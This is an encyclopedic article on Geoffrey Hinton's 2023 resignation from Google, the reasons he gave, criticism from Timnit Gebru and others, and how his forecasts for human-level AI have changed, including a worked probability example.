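# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 departure from Google and his shortened forecast for human-level AI

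## Geoffrey Hinton, Google and the events of spring 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on artificial neural networks helped to found modern artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". On 1 May 2023, aged 75, he confirmed that he had left Google after ten years so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He also said he now expected machines to become smarter than people much sooner than he had long believed. The news spread fast, and over the next two days he repeated his warning on television and at a technology conference.

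### Neural networks and backpropagation

Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970, spent a year as an apprentice carpenter, and in 1972 went to Edinburgh as a graduate student, where he began to work on neural networks (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules into the machine by hand. Hinton sided with the connectionists, who thought that a network of simple units could learn such things from data, even things as rule-like as grammar.

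A neural network is a program loosely modelled on the brain. In place of neurons it has units, or nodes, each of which holds a number (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). Each connection between two units has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly the first unit raises or lowers the second's value. A typical unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function to get its own value. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the last gives the answer, and the "hidden" layers between them do most of the computation. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which start out random and change during training.

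It is hard to know which weights to adjust. When a network labels a cat as a dog, the error could come from any of the weights in any layer. In backpropagation, the computer runs an example forward through the network and measures the error at the end. It then works backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next example.

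A toy network with only two connections is enough to show the arithmetic:

- An input of 1 passes through a first weight of 0.5, so the hidden unit has the value 0.5. That passes through a second weight of 2, so the output is 1.
- Suppose the right answer was 3. The output is off by −2, and if the error is half the square of that gap, the error is 2.
- For the second weight, the rate of change of the error is the gap times the hidden unit's value: −2 × 0.5 = −1.
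- For the first weight, the gap has to travel back through the second connection before it meets the input: −2 × 2 × 1 = −4.

Both figures are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and at this point the first weight has four times as much effect. If the computer raises each weight by a tenth of the size of its figure, the weights become 0.9 and 2.1 and the output rises from 1 to 1.89. The error falls from 2 to about 0.62. A real network repeats this step many times, on millions or billions of weights at once.

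Others invented backpropagation, though people often credit Hinton with it. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying technique of differentiation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it on neural networks in 1974, and Hinton himself has credited the basic idea to the psychologist David Rumelhart. In a 1986 paper, Hinton, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed by experiment that hidden layers trained this way form useful internal representations of the data. That paper made the method popular, and SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) credits Hinton with popularizing it.

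### From Toronto to Google

Hinton's own biography on the University of Toronto website lists postdoctoral work in Sussex and San Diego and five years at Carnegie Mellon University before he settled in Toronto. He stayed there except for three years in London, where he set up a neuroscience unit at University College. From 2004 to 2013 he also directed a Canadian research programme on neural computation, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

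In 2012, Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge. In this annual contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from a thousand categories. AlexNet's five guesses missed the right label about 15% of the time, against about 26% for the runner-up, and this result won over the wider field. AlexNet had many layers, which is what "deep" means in "deep learning", and its designers had trained it with backpropagation on more than a million labelled pictures.

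Technology companies wanted the three researchers, and the three formed a company, DNNresearch, largely to deal with the demand. It had no products. In December 2012 they put it up for auction, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the London start-up DeepMind all bid, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who warned of x-risk, wins Nobel Prize*. Hinton chose Google, which completed the purchase in March 2013 for $44 million. (Sutskever later helped to found OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT.)

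Hinton took a half-time job at Google as part of the sale and held it from 2013 to 2023, rising to Vice President and Engineering Fellow, while continuing his research at the university. Newspapers that describe him simply as a Google executive who quit leave out this academic work. In 2017 he helped found the Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research centre in Toronto, and became its chief scientific adviser.

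Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Hinton already held that award when he resigned from Google in 2023, but he did not receive the Nobel Prize in Physics until 2024.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter

Large language models, which made AI a matter of public argument in 2023, are neural networks with many billions of weights, trained to predict text. Given a passage, a model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. During training, the right answer is the word that came next in the original, so nobody has to label anything, and a large part of the written internet can serve as training data. If the model gave that word a low probability, the error is large, and backpropagation adjusts the weights. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it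 to the passage and repeats the process. After this initial training, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it can hold a conversation.

Language models build directly on Hinton's early work. A language model cannot do arithmetic on words, so it first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words with related uses get similar lists. Hinton says on the university's site that he was the first to use backpropagation to learn such embeddings.

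OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Within about four months it had more than 100 million users, according to *The Godfather of A.I. Opens Up*, an article on the business site Leaders. Microsoft built the technology into its search engine, Bing, while Google and Baidu rushed to release their own chatbots. Google, Hinton's employer, called its chatbot Bard. The company had done much of the research behind language models, but it now had to catch up in public with a much smaller company.

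In March 2023 OpenAI announced a stronger model, GPT-4. Korn reports in *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s ‘dangers’*, for CNN, that people used it in early tests and a company demonstration to draft lawsuits, pass standardised exams and build a working website from a hand-drawn sketch. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit backed by Elon Musk, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 1,000 people signed it, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Hinton's fellow laureate Bengio, but Hinton did not.

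### March to May 2023

Hinton shortened his forecast publicly before his resignation became known. On 25 March, within days of the pause letter and while he still worked at Google, CBS broadcast a long interview in which he said that general-purpose AI might be "20 years or less" away, where until recently he would have said 20 to 50. The University of Toronto reported the remark in *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*.

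In April Hinton told Google he would resign. On Thursday 27 April he spoke by telephone with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Hinton declined to say what they discussed. VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer in artificial intelligence, resigns from Google* credits the New York Times for both details. Pichai had announced that month that Google would merge Google Brain, the research group where Hinton worked, with DeepMind, which it had bought some years earlier. VentureBeat suggested that the resignation helped to explain the merger, but offered no evidence of a link beyond the timing.

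Accounts differ slightly on when Hinton left Google. On Monday 1 May, Korn wrote that he had left "last week", while Prakash wrote in Fortune that he left in May. Korn's version fits better with a farewell call on 27 April. If Korn is right, "May 2023", the date nearly everyone gives for the departure, is the date of the announcement.

The New York Times broke the news that Monday in an article by technology reporter Cade Metz. Hinton told Metz that he had once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. He confirmed his departure on Twitter the same day and gave an interview to the BBC.

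Three more conversations followed in quick succession:

- **Tuesday 2 May, in print.** MIT Technology Review published an interview with him by its senior editor for AI, Will Douglas Heaven. Other outlets were quoting it within hours, among them Fortune, in a piece by Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* also brought his Monday interview to a wide audience; in it he said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, "as far as I can tell", but might be soon.
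- **Tuesday 2 May, on television.** He told CNN's Jake Tapper that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on the technology, the phrase from which Korn, in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, took a headline.
- **Wednesday 3 May, on stage.** He spoke with Heaven again at EmTech Digital, a conference that MIT Technology Review runs.

Sources differ on the date of the conference talk, the longest and most technical of the statements from that week. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, places it two days after the New York Times article, which makes it 3 May. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a compilation on the online forum LessWrong, lists it under 4 May, perhaps because a recording appeared then. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work a person can. The full conversation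 was available as a podcast by 8 May, when MIT Technology Review (2023) put out a press release about it.

Metz's article had given Hinton's old forecast but no new number to replace it. On 2 May, a Twitter user asked Hinton how soon he now expected AI to overtake people. His reply on 3 May, two days after the news broke, became the most quoted forecast of the episode. He predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", and added that he might be totally wrong.

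### Google's response

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, responded for the company in a short statement sent to several news organisations on 1 May. VentureBeat printed the fullest text. Dean praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs in AI", thanked him for a decade of work, said he had enjoyed their many conversations and wished him well. He also noted that Google had been among the first companies to publish a set of AI principles, said it remained committed to "a responsible approach to AI", and described it as "continually learning to understand emerging risks while also innovating boldly". The BBC quoted only the remarks about the company, which made Dean's reply seem stiffer than it was.

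Dean neither disputed nor endorsed anything Hinton had said. He did not address the forecast or name a particular risk. The tone was friendly on both sides, and Hinton had written on Twitter that Google "has acted very responsibly". Google would also have found it hard to dismiss the idea of machines that surpass people, because Pichai had said in an interview broadcast in April, which Prakash quotes, that AI would one day be "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before".

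## Why he left Google

Hinton has explained his departure many times, and his emphasis has changed. In May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI. Two years later he said on a podcast that he had left mainly because he was old and wanted to retire. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, but most headlines reported only the first.

### The reasons he gave

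*The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), a Spectator interview, gives the fullest list of Hinton's reasons for leaving. The interview started at his home in north London about ten minutes after the New York Times published its story. Hinton called his reasons "complicated" and began with his age. He was 75, and he was finding technical work harder because it depends on remembering many fine details. Two days later, speaking by video from his home to the EmTech Digital audience, he said more bluntly that his memory was worse, that he forgot to do things when he programmed, and that it was time to retire.

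He also wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been "so far", and thought people would believe him more readily once he had left. Another reason was self-censorship. He told Lazarus that even if Google never tells its employees what to say, anyone who works for an organisation holds back, and he knew he did too.

He put the point more strongly to MIT Technology Review. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about "how it interacts with Google's business", and said, in a remark that The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." In context, he meant that he could not speak without worrying about the company, though the remark alone could suggest that Google had silenced him. At EmTech he added that he had recently changed his mind about digital intelligence and now suspected that it learns better than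 the brain does, which gave him something new to say.

In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked him again. This time Hinton said his main reason was that he was 75 and wanted to retire ("I've done a very bad job of that"). His wish to talk freely about AI safety at the MIT Technology Review conference affected only the timing, he said. Bartlett asked whether he could have done that as an employee. Hinton said he could have, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on whatever he liked in AI safety. But "you don't feel right saying things that will damage the big company", he said, even if you could get away with it.

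Hinton described Google's offer from memory two years later, but his account fits the friendly tone of the farewells. It also makes his departure less dramatic than the version most people heard in 2023. He stopped working because of his age, and chose that week because of the conference. He did feel constrained in what he could say, but he had imposed that constraint on himself.

Hinton could also afford to leave. He told Bartlett that he had joined Google at 65 because he needed several million dollars to be sure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would never end up on the street. He had tried to earn it by teaching an online course, which paid little. After ten years at Google, his children had enough money. Hinton did not list financial security among his reasons for leaving, but when Bartlett remarked that people still in the industry hesitate to speak openly, he said that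 being older and unemployed gave him an advantage over them.

### His quarrel with the New York Times

Metz's article said that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. A reader could easily conclude that he now planned to do so. Hinton objected the same day in a tweet, which PhoneArena's *Creator of the tech behind ChatGPT leaves Google with a warning* reproduces. He wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google", and said he had actually left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google".

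Metz's account of the departure differs only slightly from Hinton's. In both, Hinton had things to say that might hurt Google. In Metz's version he left so that he could criticize the company, while Hinton said he wanted to speak without having to consider the effect on it.

Hinton defended Google mostly by pointing to its slowness to release chatbots. He told Lazarus that Google had led the field for years and had behaved very responsibly by keeping its chatbots to itself, but "you can only do that when you're the leader". Once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, which had paid for the computing, he said, Google had no choice but to release its own. He gave Bartlett a less flattering explanation, saying that Google had possibly held back to protect its very good reputation, while OpenAI had no reputation to lose and could take the gamble.

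So Hinton's praise for Google was real but limited. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* set it beside an April 2023 Bloomberg report, based on interviews with employees, that many people at Google saw "ethical lapses" in its development of AI. By Hinton's own account, Google was cautious only while it was ahead. That is a poor reason to trust any company in a close race, and Hinton did not offer it as one. He told Metz that the competition might be impossible to stop.

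The article also started the story that Hinton regretted his life's work. Metz paraphrased him as saying that a part of him did. In the milder direct quotation next to the paraphrase, which Korn and many others repeated, Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

The evidence that Hinton regretted his work is one paraphrased sentence, and everything he said afterwards suggests otherwise. On the day the article came out, he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." He repeated the same excuse, then made a better argument that the decision to pursue the work was wise at the time, even if it turned out to be unfortunate, because until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant and uncertain. That October he told CBS's 60 Minutes that he had no regrets, because of the technology's enormous potential,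 according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*. When Bartlett asked what he would have done differently in his career, he said he wished he had spent more time with his wife and children.

Hinton was right to call it an excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. That wouldn't make the work right, and his career makes the claim itself a little doubtful. He told Bartlett that almost everybody thought neural networks were a crazy route to AI when he chose them, and that he stuck with them anyway. Without him and the few who agreed with him, others would probably have got there once computers were fast enough, but perhaps years later. Those years should matter to anyone who thinks, as Hinton now does, that the world needs time to work out how to control AI. He seems to have felt some of this. Metz reported that Hinton had stopped giving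 his old answer to people who asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it.

### Retirement, protest or whistleblowing

Google called the departure a retirement, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Hinton was 75 and tired of his own programming mistakes, but retirement alone does not explain why he timed his exit to a conference and gave the news to the New York Times.

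People who resign in protest are usually objecting to a decision by their employer, as several Google employees have. At least two engineers resigned over Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru, according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*, and Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru's manager, left after them. In 2026 several employees said publicly that they had resigned over a deal letting the Pentagon use Google's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

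Hinton did not name any decision by Google that made him leave. "I didn't leave because I was cross with anything Google was doing", he told Bartlett. He had left a job on principle before, giving up his post in the United States because of government funding of AI, according to Lazarus. In 2023, if he objected to anyone's conduct, it was the rush to market that he blamed on Microsoft, so his resignation from Google was probably not a protest.

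Hinton told CNN, "I want to sort of blow the whistle", and say that people should worry seriously about how to stop these systems getting control. Korn's headline kept the reference to whistleblowing but dropped "sort of". A whistleblower usually uses inside access to disclose wrongdoing that an organisation is hiding, and Hinton disclosed none. The closest he came to inside information was saying that Google had had chatbots for a long time before it released one, and that its language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He counted the delay in Google's favour, and PaLM's ability was a feat of engineering.

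Within the month, an opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2023) complained that Hinton's departure "looks nothing like whistle-blowing" and that, if he was serious, he should tell the public what was happening inside Google. The piece is right about the word, but it assumes that he had secrets to reveal, when his worry was about a technology that several companies were openly building and selling. "I'm sounding the alarm", the phrase he used at EmTech, as reported by MIT Sloan, fits better. Later that year, in an open letter with 23 other experts, he asked governments to protect whistleblowers by law, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023).

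Hinton said he left so that he could speak freely. That fits what he did next better than the other labels do, but he had already said a lot before leaving, which weakens the explanation.

### What he had already said while at Google

CBS (2023) broadcast its long interview with Hinton on 25 March. According to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), the reporter Brook Silva-Braga had recorded it on 1 March at the Vector Institute in Toronto. The recording almost certainly came before Hinton gave notice, which Popular Science dates to March and VentureBeat to April. It also came about two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4.

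While still at Google, Hinton gave the two opinions that startled people most in May, his shortened forecast for human-level AI and his view that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Fox News' *Lawmakers consider regulations on artificial intelligence* quoted the forecast and introduced him as a man "who works at Google." None of his later accounts suggests that anyone at Google complained.

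His statements before and after leaving compare as follows:

| Subject | March 2023, still at Google | May 2023, after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Time to AI as capable as people, or more so | 20 years or less; would not rule out five | 5 to 20 years |
| Could AI wipe out humanity? | "Not inconceivable"; laughed off a request for odds | "A significant chance"; when pressed, 50%, as the figure to give when you understand very little |
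| Is he worried? | "A bit" | Says the threat is "serious and fairly close" |
| Main danger he raises | Political leaders, Vladimir Putin above all, who would misuse AI | The machines themselves taking control, with misuse alongside |

Hinton's forecast barely changed, but his tone shifted from a half-joking concession to a plain warning, and he put a different danger first. In May he also told Metz that AI companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. That might well have been hard for a Google employee to say, since Google was then trying to catch up with OpenAI.

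It is difficult to tell how much of the change came from leaving. Hinton said at EmTech that he had completely changed his mind over the previous few months, and GPT-4 had come out in between, so he may simply have become more worried. But he told Lazarus on 1 May that he had been unable to sleep for months. If those months included the start of March, "a bit" was an understatement, which would be consistent with censoring himself. He had probably both become more worried and started to speak more freely.

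Hinton also faced gentle pressure before he went public. Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his press at Google, advised him that joining the people who predicted the end of the world risked overshadowing everything else he had achieved. According to Toronto Life, Brindle's argument was about Hinton's legacy, not Google's interests. Hinton was unmoved. He told the magazine that "the best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it", since you cannot take it with you.

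Hinton's departure enlarged his audience far more than it changed his message. When he called extinction "not inconceivable" in March, while still at Google, he made a few headlines. After he quit, he received more than a thousand interview requests over the next several months. People took the resignation as proof of sincerity because he seemed to have given something up for his opinion. It was weaker evidence of sincerity than it seemed, since by his own account he wanted to retire anyway and had the money to do it. He also kept a tie to the industry through his investment in Cohere, an AI company run by a former Google intern (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

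### Timnit Gebru and the charge of silence

Other people had warned about language models while working at Google, and had suffered more for it than Hinton did. Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI group, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with six colleagues in 2020. The paper argued, among other things, that models trained on huge amounts of internet text absorb and amplify the prejudices in it.

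Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives both sides of what followed. Gebru says the paper had passed Google's normal approval process before the company told its employees to take their names off it. She replied that she would remove hers if Google changed how it reviewed research and revealed who had criticised the paper. Otherwise, she would consider resigning. She then wrote to a group of women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day she learned she no longer had a job. Google maintained that she had resigned. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, said the paper raised valid concerns but ignored too much relevant research. In 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her exit.

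CNN's Jake Tapper raised this with Hinton on 2 May and asked whether he wished he had stood behind such whistleblowers more. Hinton did not answer directly. He said their concerns were "rather different" from his and that it was easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first". He also said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

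The reaction was angry, and much of it came from people who had lost their jobs at Google. Margaret Mitchell, whom the company forced out after Gebru, told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken up during his decade in a position of power there. She called it "a privilege" to skip over the discrimination and hate speech hurting people now and worry about something farther off. The Daily Dot reported that many in the tech world contrasted Hinton with women who had spoken out while still in their jobs.

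Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, was harsher. At Google she had organised staff against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for military drones. She says the company pushed her out in 2019; Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not supported younger colleagues when they were taking real risks. In her view, senior people who say nothing while a company punishes its critics are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". She also pointed out that women, many of them Black, had raised the alarm first, yet the response to Hinton was "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

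She replied to his remark about leaving first, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." But she thought leaving was less effective than staying, because employees who stay can collectively refuse to do the work. Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment.

Hinton replied to Rolling Stone that summer, after Gebru had said he was nowhere to be seen when she lost her job. He said he had not dealt with her at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He still thought it would be worse for humanity to lose its place to smarter machines than to suffer from prejudiced ones, but he agreed that present-day bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

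Hinton and Whittaker disagree partly over the word "existential". For Hinton, as for most people who work on AI safety, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing control over humanity's future, and by that definition a biased language model clearly ranks lower. Whittaker took him to be saying that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers do not threaten anyone's existence, and replied that they threaten the existence of the people harmed. Hinton could have conceded her point without giving up his own, and by August he had partly done so.

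The charge of silence is harder to answer. Hinton's critics accused him of leaving colleagues to fight alone, not of hiding fears of an AI takeover, which he did not yet have in 2020, when he still thought such machines were decades away. Disagreement among his friends is a decent reason for staying out of a personnel dispute whose facts he did not know, but a weaker one for saying nothing about whether Google should let its researchers publish criticism of its own technology. As a vice president with a Turing Award, he could have spoken about that quite safely.

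Gebru's case also shows that not everyone at Google had the freedom Hinton described. He said that nobody there had stopped him from speaking. By his account, the company let him do more or less as he liked for ten years and offered him the same freedom on AI safety if he stayed. But Hinton was a very eminent employee, and Google had told Gebru to take her name off a paper.

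## What he forecast, and how the forecast has moved

Most people know Hinton's forecast as a change from 30–50 years to 5–20 years. He has given many other figures since 2015, and they do not all refer to the same event. Newspapers have also confused them with his estimates of the danger and with other people's forecasts that he was only repeating. His own date for smarter-than-human AI changed a lot before May 2023 and has changed fairly little since.

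### Before 2023

There is evidence for Hinton's old view besides his own memory. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which ran in print as "The Doomsday Invention", describes a Royal Society meeting in London where Hinton gave the keynote. As the meeting wound down, Khatchadourian heard Hinton tell Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070."

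Hinton's forecast was that human-level AI was at least 55 years away, a long timeline even by the standards of the time. Bostrom had recently polled AI researchers, and the median answer gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050. The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton gave it a 25% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance of never happening.

Hinton was already gloomy. He told Bostrom he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Khatchadourian asked whether anyone could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he made almost the same remark on a Toronto stage in November 2026. He was therefore making this argument eight years before he left Google, but he had little reason to worry while he expected human-level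 AI to arrive after 2070.

### The forecasts of spring 2023

By 2023 Hinton remembered his old forecast as shorter than that. On CBS in March he said it had been 20 to 50 years, and in the New York Times five weeks later he said 30 to 50 years "or even longer". Counted from 2023, those ranges are 2043 to 2073 and 2053 to 2073 or later.

In 2015 he had ruled out any date before 2070, but both ranges include dates well before then. He may have shortened his forecast gradually in the years between. He may also have misremembered it, since people who change their minds tend to recall their old opinion as closer to the new one than it was. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* blurred the forecast further by reporting that he once thought human-level AI would take "up to 50 years", which turns the far end of his estimate into a limit.

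It is also unclear when Hinton changed his mind. Metz put it in 2022, but Hinton told the EmTech audience in May 2023 that it had happened over the last few months. The two dates probably refer to different stages. Metz's date fits Hinton's first suspicion that language models did some things better than the brain, which could easily have taken a year to become a forecast.

Hinton stated his new view in three ways within six weeks. Fortune (2023) quotes the vaguest, from his interview with MIT Technology Review. Asked about models becoming more intelligent than people, he said, "I think they're very close to it now". The interview appeared the day before he tweeted "5 to 20 years".

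| When he said it | Event | How soon | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Royal Society | "A.I." | "No sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later |
| March 2023, CBS, recalling his old view | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | 2043–2073 |
| 1 May 2023, New York Times, recalling his old view | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years "or even longer" | 2053–2073 or later |
| March 2023, CBS | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less; would not rule out five | By 2043 |
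| 2 May 2023, MIT Technology Review | Models more intelligent than people | "Very close to it now" | None given |
| 3 May 2023, Twitter | "Digital intelligence overtaking us" | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028–2043 |

### Which event he meant

The table shows Hinton using several names for what was coming, as if they were interchangeable. They aren't.

"General purpose AI" is the loosest of these terms. The University of Toronto explained it as a machine that could show human levels of intelligence. Fox News, quoting the same sentence from Hinton's CBS interview, explained it as AI with several purposes, such as speech recognition, answering questions and translation. AI could already do those things when Hinton told CBS in 2023 that general-purpose AI might arrive within 20 years, so he almost certainly meant something close to the university's version.

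"Smarter than people" is a higher bar than general-purpose AI, but it does not specify which people or which tasks. A machine can be general without being smarter than an expert at anything. Hinton has described current AI in much this way. In a BBC interview that Stellar Moments summarises without a date, he said that ten years earlier people would have laughed at the idea of an AI that answers any question "at the level of a not very good expert". Such a system is arguably general-purpose AI already, though it has not overtaken good experts.

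The phrase in his tweet, "digital intelligence overtaking us", suggests a contest between two kinds of mind in which the machines pull ahead as a group. It is the hardest of the three to put a date on. The person who prompted the tweet had asked when AI would become smarter than "a human", a much lower bar than becoming smarter than humanity.

Hinton's forecast for AI that is "smarter than people" can change by a decade depending on which people he compares it with. According to the automated summary site Puresource News, he said at the Sana AI Summit in New York in the late spring of 2026 that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and could match or exceed Einstein within 20 years.

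In the March 2023 interview, he also said "we might be" close to computers that come up with ideas for improving themselves, according to News On 6's *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential*. He gave no number for this milestone, which could come before or after AI matches people at everything else. The same article quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, who thought that the technology that companies were building did not naturally lead to artificial general intelligence and said, "I don't think we're close to that."

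Whichever event he meant, Hinton's forecast of "5 to 20 years" was incomplete. He did not say how likely he thought it was to happen within that range, or give a median, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have happened. He also named no test for deciding whether it had happened, so two people could agree on every fact about a future system and still disagree about whether it qualified. By adding that he might be totally wrong, he also allowed that it might never happen.

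All of that is acceptable in a tweet, but people who quote the range as a measurement give it a precision that he disclaimed in the same sentence.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that Hinton thought human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 20. Suppose also that the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution is commonly used for waiting times because they cannot be negative and can be very long.

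- The natural logarithms of 5 and 20 are 1.61 and 3.00. The midpoint is 2.30, which is the logarithm of 10. The median is therefore 10 years, or May 2033.
- On a bell curve, the 90% point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. Here the distance is 0.69, so one standard deviation is 0.69 ÷ 1.28 = 0.54.
- December 2026 is about 3.6 years after the tweet, and the logarithm of 3.6 is 1.28. That is 1.89 standard deviations below the middle, and about 3% of the curve lies lower still.

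On this reading, Hinton gave AI about a 3% chance of overtaking people by December 2026, 10% by May 2028 and 50% by May 2033.

Read the same way, his old forecast of 30 to 50 years has a median of 38.7 years, which falls near the start of 2062. In that case, his change of mind brought the median forward by almost 29 years. If his old view was instead the 20 to 50 years he gave CBS, the old median falls in late 2054 and the shift is about 22 years.

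Because the old range is narrow for such a distant forecast, this treatment also gives human-level AI less than one chance in a thousand of arriving within 20 years. Hinton can hardly have been that sure, and "or even longer" suggests he wasn't thinking in percentiles.

The new range is also sensitive to the assumption. "Without much confidence" might mean that he gave the range only an even chance of being right, with a quarter of the probability below 5 years and a quarter above 20. The median would stay at 2033, but the chance of arrival by December 2026 would rise from 3% to 16%. Both readings are consistent with what he wrote, so the forecast is very hard to score early.

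### Arrival dates since May 2023

Hinton appeared on CBS's 60 Minutes that October. CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) introduces him as believing that AI systems may be more intelligent than we know. In *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could surpass humans*, Huddleston interpreted the interview to mean that AI could surpass human intelligence within five years. Hinton made a narrower claim on the programme, that in five years AI might well be able to reason better than people.

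Hinton first put a probability on his forecast in early 2024, in the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at Oxford. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said AI would get smarter than people in the next 20 years "with a probability of 0.5", and would probably be much smarter within a hundred. That implies a median of 2044, over a decade later than the median in the worked example and past the end of the range he had tweeted nine months before. Either he had become more cautious or he had never meant the range the way most readers took it.

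In an interview with CBS in April 2025, Hinton gave a new forecast of 4 to 19 years, which is 2029 to 2044. Both ends are a year later than in his tweet of May 2023. The new range looks like the old one with one year subtracted, though two years had passed. Even so, Hinton said that AI "has developed even faster than I thought", and PPC Land called the new forecast a significant acceleration.

He added that there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", meaning by 2035. That is sooner than he forecast in the Romanes Lecture but no change from the tweet, because the distribution in the worked example already gives a 63% chance by that date. Reporters disagreed about what "it" was. PPC Land wrote of superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at almost everything, while Fortune wrote of artificial general intelligence, which needs only humanlike abilities.

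In August 2025 he spoke at Ai4, an industry conference. Worth quotes him as giving "maybe five, maybe ten years" before AI systems surpass human intelligence in most domains. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*, relying on Forbes, says artificial general intelligence could be as little as a few years away. The two accounts can both be right, because "as little as" gives only the near end of a range, but the second would leave readers with a much shorter forecast.

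That December, he predicted that in 2026 AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs", as Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*. This forecast has a one-year deadline, but it concerns employment and does not require AI to be smarter than people.

Fortune (2026) reports that at the Sana summit in 2026, he expected AI to surpass human intelligence within his remaining lifetime. He was 78, so on average that means roughly ten years. Stellar Moments also gives ten years as his personal estimate for superintelligence. In November 2026, before a summit in Dublin, he said he had been going around warning that AI might get smarter than people within ten years.

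| When he said it | Event | How soon | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, 60 Minutes | AI reasons better than people | "May well", in five years | 2028 |
| Early 2024, Romanes Lecture | Smarter than people | 50% within 20 years | Even chance by 2044 |
| Early 2024, Romanes Lecture | Much smarter than people | Probably within 100 years | By 2124 |
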